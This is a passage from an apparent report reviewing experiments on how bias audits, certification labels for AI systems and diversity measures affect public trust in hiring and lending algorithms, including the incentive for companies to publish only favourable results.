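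Many participants therefore relied on a one-line verdict even when it contradicted the figures beside it. Gaba and colleagues didn't test a favourable verdict, such as "independent auditors found no bias", but one could plausibly mislead people in the same way. If so, the summary sentence in a press release, which the company usually writes, would matter more than the table of impact ratios behind it.

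Two years later, some of the same researchers showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, diagrams explaining how a model decided whether to approve loans (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*). The model was severely biased. In one test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.06. The better people understood the model, the less they trusted it, and the analysis suggests this was because they noticed the bias.

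The researchers then replaced the biased model with one constrained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. This raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, when the diagrams were easy to understand. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants audits to build deserved trust, because people trusted the fairer system more.

But Kaufman and colleagues also raised trust without making the model any fairer. They compared two diagrams of the biased model, one of which made the bias harder to notice. People who saw that diagram trusted the model more, by 0.20 standard deviations, although they understood it almost as well. Hiding the bias raised trust nearly half as much as removing it, and would presumably cost much less, but the two effects are only roughly comparable because the other comparison used different diagrams.

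Readers may not notice that they have missed something. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes a study in which 35 people working in human resources and 35 job seekers used a dashboard designed to explain fairness measures to non-experts. Participants' sense of how well they understood the measures was only weakly related to their performance, and the HR employees were no better than the job seekers at judging their own understanding. The time participants spent was the only predictor of whether they correctly identified a group the system was biased against. This is a problem for a notice that most applicants will skim.

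### What people would give up for equal error rates

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, measured how people weigh fairness against other goals. They surveyed 9,030 American adults between May and July 2022, in a conjoint experiment with a preregistered analysis. Some participants considered decisions about jailing defendants before trial, and others considered decisions about bank loans. Each person saw ten pairs of decision-makers and chose one from each pair. A pair could contain two humans, two algorithms or one of each.

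For bank loans, every profile gave three randomly chosen percentages: how many borrowers defaulted, how many low-risk white applicants the decision-maker wrongly refused, and how many low-risk minority applicants it wrongly refused. The researchers defined unfairness as the difference between the last two. They told participants that such differences raise concerns about racial discrimination, but participants had to calculate the difference themselves.

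Each additional percentage point of defaults reduced a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by 4.3 points. Each additional point of wrongly refused applicants reduced it by 3.6 points if they were from a minority and 2.6 if they were white. Each point of difference between the two refusal rates reduced it by only another 0.8 points. The ranking was the same for jail decisions, where participants valued eliminating a 20-point difference about as much as cutting both error rates by three points.

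The 0.8 captures only part of what a fairer system would change, so it doesn't show that people hardly care about bias. Narrowing the gap between two error rates means changing at least one of them, and people also care about the rates themselves. Suppose a bank's algorithm wrongly refuses 4% of white applicants and 8% of minority applicants. The loan results imply roughly the following effects.

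| Change to the algorithm | Effect on its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Cut the minority rate from 8% to 4% | +17.6 points |
| Set both rates to 6% | +5.2 points |
| Raise the white rate from 4% to 8% | −7.2 points |
| Cut loan defaults by one percentage point | +4.3 points |

The first three changes all make the groups equal on this measure. Participants strongly favoured the one that reduces unjust refusals of minority applicants and disliked the one that increases unjust refusals of white applicants to match. A published statement that "error rates are now equal across groups" could describe any of the three. Readers would need each group's error rates before and after the change to judge it as these participants did.

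When Bansak and Paulson asked participants directly about their priorities, more ranked equal error rates as the most important goal (26% for jail decisions and 24% for loans) than low error rates (20% and 18%). Yet error rates had mattered more than equality in participants' actual choices. People may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have given the answer they thought they should. Surveys that ask people whether they want fair AI probably overstate how much a good audit result would change their behaviour.

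Participants may also have neglected fairness because they had to calculate it. Bansak and Paulson looked for signs of this by comparing people who spent more or less time on the survey, and people with and without a college degree. Fairness had about the same weight in every group. But participants never saw the difference as a separate figure, whereas New York's audit summaries include the impact ratio, so their readers might give fairness more weight.

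Participants also preferred human decision-makers. They chose a human over an algorithm 7.6 percentage points more often for jail decisions and 4.3 points more often for loans, even though the performance figures for both came from the same ranges. For jail decisions, an algorithm could have offset this preference by lowering the crime rate by about eight points, but even eliminating the largest possible racial difference, 40 points, would not have been enough. A good fairness result alone would therefore do little to overcome a general reluctance to let algorithms make such decisions.

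Similarly, *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) found that support for algorithms designed to have an equal impact on different groups fell sharply as the algorithms became less accurate than the alternative.

### Comparisons with human recruiters

Hiring software usually replaces human decisions, so applicants may care less about whether it is perfectly fair than about whether it is fairer than a recruiter. Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters*, tested this comparison in three experiments with 1,382 people in total. Participants learned that more, or fewer, women or members of racial minorities were hired when an algorithm was used than when recruiters decided.

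When the algorithm increased these groups' hires, people rated it higher for ability, benevolence and integrity, which psychologists commonly use to measure how trustworthy someone seems. They were also more willing to adopt the algorithm and follow its recommendations. When it reduced the groups' hires, the opposite happened. Arnestad and colleagues conclude that auditing hiring algorithms and publicising the comparison matter for public acceptance.

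These experiments are the best evidence in this report that a good result can raise trust. The comparison with recruiters may work because it tells people something they didn't expect. People who never suspected a banking app of favouring men learn little from hearing that it doesn't, but many would be surprised to hear that software hires more women than recruiters do.

However, software can compare favourably with recruiters and still be unfair. Suppose a company's recruiters interviewed 20% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants, and its new software picks 20% and 14%. The company can truthfully announce that the software selects 40% more women than its recruiters did. It could also report an impact ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Both figures are useful, but a company that wants to be trusted has a reason to publish only the first.

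Managers respond to such comparisons too. *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms* (2023) reports on about 400 managers and executives who built and evaluated hiring algorithms between 2019 and 2022. They were half as likely to recommend an algorithm that reduced the number of women hired as one that left the number unchanged or raised it. Even a slight reduction made them less likely to recommend an algorithm, and fear of breaking the law didn't explain this. They showed no similar reaction to how an algorithm affected applicants of different ages or countries of origin.

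That last result is a problem for the argument that building trust justifies processing sensitive data. A company in the EU can usually test for differences between men and women without using special category data. The managers reacted to those differences but not to differences by country of origin, which is closer to ethnicity. Participants in Arnestad and colleagues' experiments responded to news about racial minorities, so the managers may not be typical. But the experiments on the banking app, the investment models and the loan diagrams all centred on bias between men and women, so they can't show how much trust a test for ethnic bias would earn.

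### The incentive to publish only good results

If bad results lower trust, a company has a reason not to publish them. In the banking app experiment, news of equal treatment gained the advisor a net one user out of 124, while news of the 30% to 10% split lost it a net 22 out of 121. At those rates, a company that promised in advance to publish whatever it found would need to be about 96% sure of a good result before it could expect to gain users. The exact percentage means little, because a gain of one person could easily be chance. But if losses are anywhere near this much larger than gains, the safest policy for a company is to test in private and publish only good news, or not to test at all.

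Economists have an argument for why companies shouldn't be able to hide poor results by staying silent. Imagine equal numbers of companies with impact ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, all of which can prove their ratio at no cost. If nobody publishes, readers assume that every company has the average, 0.80. The companies with 0.95 and 0.85 gain by publishing, so they do. Readers then lower their estimate for the silent companies to 0.70, the average of those that remain. That gives the companies with 0.75 a reason to publish, and only those with 0.65 stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

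It depends on readers treating silence as a bad sign. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Those with the information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. In the example above, if readers went on assuming 0.80, companies with ratios of 0.75 and 0.65 would stay silent and readers would overrate them by an average of 0.10.

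Rejected applicants get even less feedback than players in a laboratory experiment, and they often can't tell whether a company that publishes no audit is hiding bad results. Under New York's audit law, such a company may be exempt. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. Assuming the worst about every silent employer would be unfair, but as long as readers don't, employers with bad results can stay silent with little consequence.

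Readers also have reason to discount published good results, because a company can choose which tool, period, jobs and measure to report. Suppose a fair system has a 90% chance of passing any one test and a biased system has a 30% chance. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a system is fair should be 75% confident after it passes a single test. If the company instead runs five independent tests and publishes only the best result, a fair system is almost certain to pass at least one, but a biased system now has an 83% chance of doing so. A published pass should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 55%.

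Publishing a bad result could have benefits that these experiments didn't measure. Participants learned about a gap but not whether the company had found it through its own audit, admitted it or fixed it. A company that did all three might keep more of its users than the banking app did, and its later good results would be more believable. Real cases are scarce because few organisations volunteer bad news, although the city of Amsterdam did so about a welfare algorithm.

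Regulators could reduce the incentive by making every organisation publish the same measure, even an incomplete one. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied an artificial market in which people could delegate tasks to AI systems whose accuracy and data quality, rather than fairness, were hidden and varied. When the researchers showed the accuracy of every system but nothing about its data, participants became much better at avoiding poor systems, though this helped less when poor systems dominated the market. Participants didn't use AI more often overall, but they changed which systems they relied on, as they should after a useful audit.

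Erlei and colleagues decided what to disclose, so no seller in their market could hide a bad figure. They note that outside the laboratory, companies tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily when their products are healthy, whereas mandatory labels also reveal the unhealthy ones. Even with full information, people relied on good systems less than they should have. In a market where participants could see both accuracy and data quality, they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than if they had delegated everything.

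## Experiments with certification labels on AI systems

A certification label, or seal, shows that a system has met a stated standard, usually after an audit. Most applicants will never read a table of impact ratios, but they might notice a label. Similar labels already appear on organic food and electrical appliances, and several companies and governments have begun to develop them for AI.

Experiments with these labels conflict. In some, a label raised trust considerably, and in others it made no detectable difference.

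### How a label shortens an audit

The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, developed the Digital Trust Label. When a company requests an audit, outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria, and a separate committee of auditing experts reviews their report. The company must fix any shortcomings before it gets the label, which lasts three years and requires two audits in that time.

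The label condenses its criteria into one mark and four headings. Twelve criteria concern security, eight data protection, nine reliability and six "fair user interaction", the heading closest to a bias audit. Under that heading, for example, a company must treat all users equally and must not use their data to discriminate on service or price.

People seem to find the label's fairness heading the hardest to understand. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people with no expertise in AI about the label. Eleven said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said so of the criteria for fair user interaction. The sample is small, though a gap that large is hard to put down to chance. People in a later survey still considered fairness important, rating the importance of fair user interaction at 81 out of 100,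 above reliability and a little below security.

Experiments on labels are only indirect evidence about bias audits, because none of those described here isolates the effect of a label's fairness claim. If a label that covers four qualities, including fairness and security, raises trust by nine points, the whole increase could come from the promise of better security.

A mark also doesn't show how narrowly a system passed. If a label required an impact ratio of at least 0.80, systems with ratios of 0.81 and 0.99 would get the same mark, while one with 0.79 would get none. Applicants also couldn't tell whether a system with a good overall ratio had poor ratios for particular jobs, as happened in the pymetrics records. A label with several grades would lose less information. Pfeuffer (2026), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, studied three-level labels for data security and privacy,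 aiming to help people distrust some products as well as trust others. But companies with a poor grade are unlikely to display it unless the law requires them to.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

After the interviews, Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, whose mix of ages and sexes matched the census. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (diagnosing illness, hiring or approving loans) and one low-stakes use (recommending music, planning routes or comparing prices). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label and rated the two systems again, this time knowing that both had received it.

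| | Average before | Change with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues call the effects small to medium, with sizes from 0.27 to 0.51. These figures are the average change divided by how much the changes varied from person to person. Dividing instead by how much the original ratings varied gives 0.18 to 0.30. These lower figures are better for comparing this survey with most other experiments on labels, because the calculation is closer to the one researchers use when they compare separate groups of people.

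Everyone in the survey saw the label, so no group rated the systems twice without it. People who have just read about a label and then answer the same question again can easily guess which way their answer is supposed to move. This doesn't always produce a change. People in the financial app experiment also answered twice, and good news about fairness hardly affected whether they would use the app. But some of the nine points may come from the survey's design.

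Another result suggests that people liked having a label more than they liked what it covered. About 81% of participants said they would prefer an AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns, so at least a quarter wanted a label without agreeing that this one was adequate for their concerns. Some interviewees had wanted to know how accurate the AI was, which the label didn't cover, and a few feared that a label without this information could lead to "blind trust".

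In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) compared separate groups to avoid the problem of asking the same people twice. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an invented AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some learned that MyJob had a certification label for trustworthy AI. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their intention to use such systems. A third experiment added systems that recommended music or TV series or assessed university applications.

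| Experiment | People | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 in total | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second, detailed label | 232 in total | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third, detailed label | 846 | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The label raised trust every time, but the size of the effect varied widely, and nothing obvious in the designs explains why. The same simple label on the same hiring system raised competence ratings by 0.95 points in the first experiment and 2.06 in the second, a difference much too large to be chance. The detailed label added 2.63 points in the second experiment but only about 0.8 in the third, even for MyJob.

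The third experiment is probably the best guide, because its 846 participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. De Almeida and colleagues recruited participants for the first two through social media and direct messages, and most were people in their twenties in Germany. In the third experiment, the label still raised ratings of competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, more than twice the effect on a comparable measure in the Swiss survey.

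The detailed label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an EU expert group, one of which concerns non-discrimination. In the second experiment, people who saw this list rated MyJob's competence 0.55 points higher than people who saw the simple label. The list showed what the standard covered but not how well MyJob had met each requirement. This result resembles the response of the Singaporean participants who gave better grades to companies that explained their technology, even though they had not read any explanation.

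The systems in these experiments were fictional and had never been tested for bias. The whole gain in trust came from a label and a few sentences of text. A company could presumably get the same gain from a general label based on an audit that never compared ethnic groups, so these results do little to support processing data on ethnicity to build trust.

### Experiments in which labels made no difference

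The preregistered online study *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, but they did increase trust in the system among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification the most, although they understood verification seals the least.

A later experiment tested verification in more detail. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in a German-based online panel to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. For most of them the adviser was an AI system called FinBot, which came in three versions:

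- **No assurance.** Participants read only that the bank had used FinBot since 2022.
- **Certified.** TÜV, an organisation well known in Germany for its car safety checks, had tested FinBot and found that it met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes.
- **Formally verified.** A mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot delivered the results it was supposed to deliver.

Formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee than testing, because a proof covers every possible input, while testing covers a finite number of cases and can miss faults in the rest. A proof could show, for example, that FinBot recommends a low-risk portfolio to every risk-averse customer, whatever else that customer enters. If people judged assurance by its strength, the verified adviser should have done best.

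Neither certification nor verification raised trust in the experiment. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with certification and 3.04 with verification, and the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to find an effect like the one in *Beyond Black Boxes*. Given the number of people in each group and how much their answers varied, certification could plausibly have raised trust by about 0.1 points at most.

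Compared with people who had no assurance, those with the verified FinBot felt surer that they knew how the adviser worked and what its limits were, but they apparently did not trust it more.

Studies of seals for online shops, a much older line of research, also conflict. Tausch and colleagues cite two studies by Kim and colleagues, one from 2008 that found labels had no effect on trust and one from 2016 that found higher trust and fewer worries about shopping sites. So AI's unfamiliarity isn't the only reason findings on labels disagree.

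### Possible reasons for the conflict

The table shows the main trust ratings, converted to a common scale from 0 to 100. For *Beyond Black Boxes*, it shows the competence ratings from the third experiment.

| | Trust without a label | Trust with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| De Almeida and colleagues | 54.5 | 67.7 |
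| Tausch and colleagues, certified adviser | 54.0 | 51.5 |

One theory is that labels help only when trust is already low. Wischnewski and colleagues used this theory to explain their result. They drew on work by Adam and colleagues, who found a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which a seal on a website added nothing. The table doesn't fit this theory well. Without a label, people trusted FinBot and the systems in *Beyond Black Boxes* about equally, but a label increased trust only in the latter. The Swiss participants trusted low-stakes AI much more than either, even without a label, and a label still increased their trust.

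Scharowski and colleagues concluded that labels matter more when stakes are high. De Almeida and colleagues found no such difference, although their participants clearly regarded job and university applications as more consequential than music and TV recommendations. The starting scores in the table may explain this disagreement. Low-stakes systems in the Swiss survey started closer to 100, which left less room for improvement. The label closed 18% of the remaining distance for high-stakes systems and 20% for low-stakes ones, so on that measure the two studies roughly agree.

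People wanted labels more for high-stakes uses. When the Swiss participants had to choose, 63% preferred to see the label on the high-stakes system and 22% on the low-stakes one. That preference is reasonable even if the label doesn't have a larger effect on high-stakes systems.

The text beside the label seems to deserve more attention than it has received. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, participants read that a certified system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", and then answered questions about whether they trusted it. Tausch and colleagues were more candid, ending their description of the certified FinBot with a warning that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Their description of the verified version similarly warned that the proof didn't cover standards and processes.

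The warnings may have cancelled out the reassurance. Researchers could test this by showing people the same label with and without the warning. If the label increased trust only without the warning, that would be a problem for anyone who wants labels to build deserved trust, because an honest label has to state its limits. Companies would also have a reason to leave the limits out, as HireVue did when it quoted its auditor.

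What the comparison group read also matters. In the third experiment of *Beyond Black Boxes*, people who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", so the gap between the two groups may partly reflect suspicion of the uncertified system. People who saw the FinBot without assurance read nothing about certification and had no reason to hold its absence against the bank. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Beyond Black Boxes* found even larger gains in its first two experiments, which apparently included no such statement.

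#### Trust in whoever issues the label

People who rely on a label use the issuer's judgement instead of their own, so they still have to trust an organisation, though a different one. If someone has never heard of the issuer, or thinks it will certify anyone who pays, they have little reason to care about its label.

The finding by Wischnewski and colleagues fits this account, but researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, and those who trust the issuer may differ from others in many ways. If a seal has no effect on average but raises trust by four points among the half of people who trust the issuer, it must lower trust by four points among the other half. The loss would be smaller if the seal raised average trust by an amount too small for the study to detect, but a label from a distrusted issuer could still plausibly reduce trust.

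Someone whose ethnic group has had bad experiences with employers and public authorities may also have less faith in an official certifier. If so, the label would work best on applicants least worried about discrimination, rather than on the people a bias audit is meant to reassure.

The interviewees in Switzerland wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation with no vested interest. In separate interviews summarised by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, 15 experts and 15 lay users also preferred independent certifiers. Both groups wanted certification of high-risk AI to be mandatory, with tests under real conditions, frequent checks and stronger government oversight.

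The label in *Beyond Black Boxes* had very strong credentials, which may partly explain its large effects. A specialised foundation awarded it, a panel of experts did the checking, and the criteria came from an EU expert group. But a familiar issuer isn't enough, because TÜV is a household name in Germany and its label on FinBot did not increase trust.

#### Whether people understand the label

The mathematical proof may have failed to impress participants because they didn't understand it. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that few people know what formal verification is and that their materials didn't explain it at length. People unfamiliar with it may see such a proof as another vague claim from a bank, even if it would satisfy a computer scientist.

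People can also read too much into a label. Tausch and colleagues describe how Houston and Taylor studied a seal called WebTrust in the early days of online shopping. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers who saw it expected better products. An applicant might likewise take a data security label as evidence that a hiring tool is fair. This misunderstanding would raise trust, so greater trust in an experiment isn't a sign that people understood the label correctly.

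If that happens often, clearer labels could earn less trust than vague ones. A label that stated only "this tool's selection rates for men and women differ by less than a fifth" would give applicants an accurate idea of what was checked, but it might worry those who had assumed the rates were equal. None of the experiments compared a precise claim like this with a general one.

The number of labels will also matter. One Swiss interviewee complained that consumers could hardly tell apart the roughly 20 existing labels for organic food. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, see one label with an explanation next to it. De Almeida and colleagues note that no official, internationally accepted label for trustworthy AI exists yet, and that their label's novelty may limit how well the results apply outside the experiment. They also didn't check whether participants had noticed or understood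 the label.

#### What people say and what they do

Tausch and colleagues raise the possibility that labels may affect behaviour even when they don't change how much trust people report. Participants decided how much of a €100,000 sum to hand over, and on average they handed over more when the assurance was stronger.

| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | €51,700 | €50,000 |
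| FinBot, certified | €54,500 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | €56,000 | €65,000 |
| Certified human adviser | €59,700 | €62,500 |

The differences between the three versions of FinBot were not significant, although the median jumped by €15,000 and Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may influence people without their realising it. Going by the spread of the investments, the true average effect of verification could be anything from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000 in the amount invested. Many people also chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people changing their minds could move the median a long way.

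The gap between attitudes and behaviour doesn't explain the conflicting results. Both studies that found positive effects relied on what people said they would do, but in this experiment certification had no clear effect on either stated trust or investment. The investments were also made with imaginary money.

Participants who said they trusted their adviser more also invested more. Differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much they invested, so anything that raised trust would probably have some effect on what people did.

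### Distrust of systems without a label

Certifying one AI system can make people think less of an uncertified one. In the third experiment of *Beyond Black Boxes*, half of the participants rated a certified system and an uncertified one, while the other half rated two uncertified ones. People who had seen a certified system rated the competence of the uncertified one at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who hadn't. They were also less willing to use it, by about the same amount. They rated its goodwill and integrity slightly lower too, but those differences could be due to chance.

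This effect complicates the claim that labels build trust in AI generally, although a company with a label may welcome it. If the results applied to a whole market in which 20% of systems had a label, each labelled system would gain 0.79 points for competence and each unlabelled one would lose 0.29, so average trust would fall slightly (0.2 × 0.79 − 0.8 × 0.29 = −0.07). It would rise only if more than about 27% of systems had a label. The loss was measured in people who had read that labels exist and that a particular system hadn't received one. Employers rarely mention that a system has no label, so the real loss would probably be smaller until labels became common enough for applicants to look for them.

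Whether the loss is deserved depends on why a system has no label. Suppose again that half of all systems are fair and that a bias test passes 90% of the fair ones and 30% of the biased ones. Suppose also that every company applies for the label, and that it has further requirements, on security and other matters, which only 40% of systems meet, whether fair or biased.

| What a person knows about the system | Chance that it is fair |
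|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| It has the label | 75% |
| It doesn't have the label | 42% |
| It failed the bias test | 12.5% |

A person who sees no label should suspect bias only slightly more, because most unlabelled systems fell short on something other than bias. If many companies never apply, perhaps because they can't afford the audit, a missing label is even weaker evidence. A published audit with a poor result would be far more informative. De Almeida and colleagues warn that the harm to unlabelled systems would get worse if certification were slow or favoured some companies.

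### When a certified system makes mistakes

A label creates expectations, so people might react more harshly when a certified system performs badly. Tausch and colleagues tested this by telling half the participants that their investment with the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year.

This had a very large effect on trust, which differed by 1.25 standard deviations between the two groups, even though participants read that market conditions had contributed to the result. People gave a lot of weight to one outcome that was partly luck, after giving little to a test or a mathematical proof. But failure did not clearly reduce trust in the certified or verified FinBot more than in the one with no assurance. The loss of trust differed somewhat across the four advisers, but no two differed significantly when compared directly. Tausch and colleagues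 suspect that the human adviser may have lost the most trust. Ratings of mistrust and dependability showed no such pattern.

In another experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, so they saw for themselves how well it worked. The system was either reliable or unreliable, with or without a certification. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a commercial summary of the research paper of that name, reports that average trust before use was 3.53 with certification and 3.19 without. People also intended to be slightly less vigilant with a certified system.

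Once people had used the system, certification no longer had a direct effect on their trust, which depended most on whether the system worked. But certification made people more likely to feel that an unreliable system had fallen short of their expectations, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

So certification can make trust fall further without leaving the system less trusted than an uncertified one. Suppose trust in an uncertified system falls from 3.2 to 2.8 after a series of errors, while trust in a certified one falls from 3.5 to 2.8. The certified system has lost 0.7 points instead of 0.4, but people now trust the two equally. The company gained some trust from the label, but only until people had their own experience of the system. The summary doesn't include the figures needed to tell whether the certified system ended up less trusted, and the indirect effect it reports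 is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups would be.

OwnYourAI also reports that people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if the system was certified. This apparent benefit could equally reflect better judgement or less caution. If a system is right 60 times out of 100, someone who follows half of its advice at random accepts 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. If a label persuades them to follow 70% of the advice, they accept 42 correct answers but also 28 wrong ones. To show that certification improves judgement, researchers would need to find that people also rejected wrong advice at least as often as they did without it.

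Participants in both experiments found out how the system had performed, which rejected applicants rarely do. If a certified hiring tool were biased, applicants' disappointment would come later and all at once, when a journalist or a court exposed the bias. They could then also lose trust in fair systems with the same label.

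## When equality measures make unfair organisations look fair

The certification experiments suggest that people lose trust in a system once they see it fail. But bias can be harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis or a bad investment, and a company's visible efforts to be fair may make it harder still. Psychologists have tested this with diversity structures, which are equality measures such as a diversity policy, a training programme or an award.

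*Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) describes six experiments on the "illusion of fairness". The paper reports that White people and men think a company treats minorities or women more fairly if it has a diversity structure, even when they have seen evidence that it doesn't treat them fairly. The experiments measured perceived fairness instead of trust, since participants didn't have to rely on the company for anything. But people who think a company's procedures are fair have less reason to be wary of it.

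### A shortlist of seven men and three women

The experiment most like a bias audit was about adverse impact in hiring. Kaiser and colleagues recruited 66 White men online and told them about Smith & Simon, an invented investment company that made all its managers take a training programme. Half read about "Fostering Women's Success", which covered gender diversity and rewarding good work without discriminating against women. The other half read about "Fostering Employee Success", described in almost the same words but without mentioning women.

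The men then had two and a half minutes to study a list of 20 male and 20 female applicants, with their experience, education and test scores. Each male applicant had a female counterpart with identical qualifications. The participants then spent a minute looking at the company's interview shortlist, which contained the seven highest-scoring men and the three highest-scoring women.

The women's impact ratio was 0.43, far below the four-fifths threshold. This alone is weak evidence of unfairness, because a lottery among 40 people would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 27% of the time. The applicants' qualifications are stronger evidence. The ten best applicants were five men and five women, but the company chose the sixth- and seventh-best men over the fourth- and fifth-best women.

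| Average answer, from 1 to 7 | Women's programme | General programme |
|---|---|---|
| The company's procedures are fair to women | 5.65 | 5.05 |
| Would side with women who sued the company | 2.57 | 3.23 |

The training programme raised perceived fairness by 0.72 standard deviations and reduced support for a lawsuit by 0.49, although the second result was only borderline statistically significant. Both groups remembered the shortlist about equally well, and neither thought the women were less qualified. The programme therefore seems to have changed how the men interpreted the shortlist rather than what they noticed.

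Even the men who read about the general programme rated the company's fairness to women at 5.05 out of 7, so diversity training did not cause most of their complacency. One reason for it may be that both groups underestimated the number of women who applied. On average, they remembered about 15 women among the 40 applicants, instead of 20, and 3.5 women among the ten on the shortlist. Those numbers would give an impact ratio of about 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. A published audit that states the ratio would at least spare readers this mistake.

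### A reassuring statement beside good or bad figures

Another of the experiments varied the company's statement and its record separately. It used answers from 243 White American adults, half of whom read Smith & Simon's diversity statement. The others read a similar mission statement without the references to diversity and non-discrimination.

Some participants also saw charts showing that the company had promoted 28% of its White employees and 10% of its minority employees over five years. Others saw a rate of 25% for both groups, and the rest saw no figures. Everyone then read a mock newspaper article about a Black broker who was suing the company for racial discrimination. The article included evidence that made the claim plausible but not certain.

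The diversity statement raised the company's average rating for fairness to minorities from 4.33 to 4.63 out of 7. The average was 5.25 among people who saw equal promotion rates, 4.35 among those who saw no promotion figures and 3.88 among those who saw unequal rates. The 1.37-point gap between equal and unequal rates was more than four times the effect of the statement.

Kaiser and colleagues found no sign that the statement's effect differed between the three groups, and concluded that it made the company look fairer whatever the company's record. That finding supports their conclusion less than it appears to, because when they analysed each group separately, the effect was statistically significant only among people who saw no figures. Among those who saw unequal promotion rates, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about a third of the time. The experiment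 is decent evidence that a diversity statement reassures people who know nothing about a company's record. The shortlist experiment is better evidence that people can stay reassured after seeing a bad record.

### Less sympathy for people who complain

Much discrimination comes to light only because somebody complains, so other people's reactions to complaints matter. In one experiment, 39 White male students examined the pay of ten men and ten women who were equivalent on average in job level, seniority, education and motivation. The women earned 81% as much as the men. Students who had read only neutral material about the company put the likelihood of sex discrimination there at 8.53 on a ten-point scale. Those who had read about its diversity statement and diversity training still mostly thought that the company discriminated, but they put the likelihood at 6.85.

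Kaiser and colleagues also used a real class action, which women won in 2010 after accusing the drug company Novartis of discriminating in pay and promotion. White men read one of two versions of a shortened New York Times article about the case. Only one version included a sentence in which a Novartis lawyer pointed out that *Working Mother* magazine had listed the company among the 100 best in the country for ten years in a row. Including that sentence lowered the men's rating of the women's case from 4.87 to 4.22 out of 7.

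People may also think less of the person who complains. In an experiment, 150 White adults read the same account of the Black broker's lawsuit, half after reading his employer's diversity statement and half after reading its mission statement. Those who had read the diversity statement found the claim less valid and liked the broker less, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each case. They also tended to see him as more of a troublemaker, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

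Diversity structures may have the same effect inside a company. Kaiser and colleagues asked 53 White people with management experience to list what their employer did either for diversity or for the environment. The participants then judged a Black employee's discrimination claim as if a colleague had made it. Those who had listed diversity efforts rated the claim's legitimacy at 3.50 out of 7, compared with 4.86 among those who had listed environmental efforts. If bias audits work similarly, an employer's audit could make its HR staff slower to take a complaint seriously, even if no applicant hears about the audit.

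Judges seem to respond to diversity structures too. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study by Edelman and others of more than 1,000 US federal civil rights decisions over 35 years. Judges increasingly treated having such structures as evidence that an employer complied with the law, without asking whether the structures worked. Diversity structures often don't work. Kaiser and colleagues also cite research by Kalev and others on more than 700 organisations, in which most of these structures had no relationship with later racial diversity among managers, and training against managers' biases was followed by a decline in that diversity.

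These findings make the symbolic argument for processing sensitive data harder to defend, because that argument is strongest when misplaced trust does little harm. If reassurance also makes people doubt those who report discrimination, an ineffective audit could leave victims worse off than no audit would.

### Whether women and minorities are reassured too

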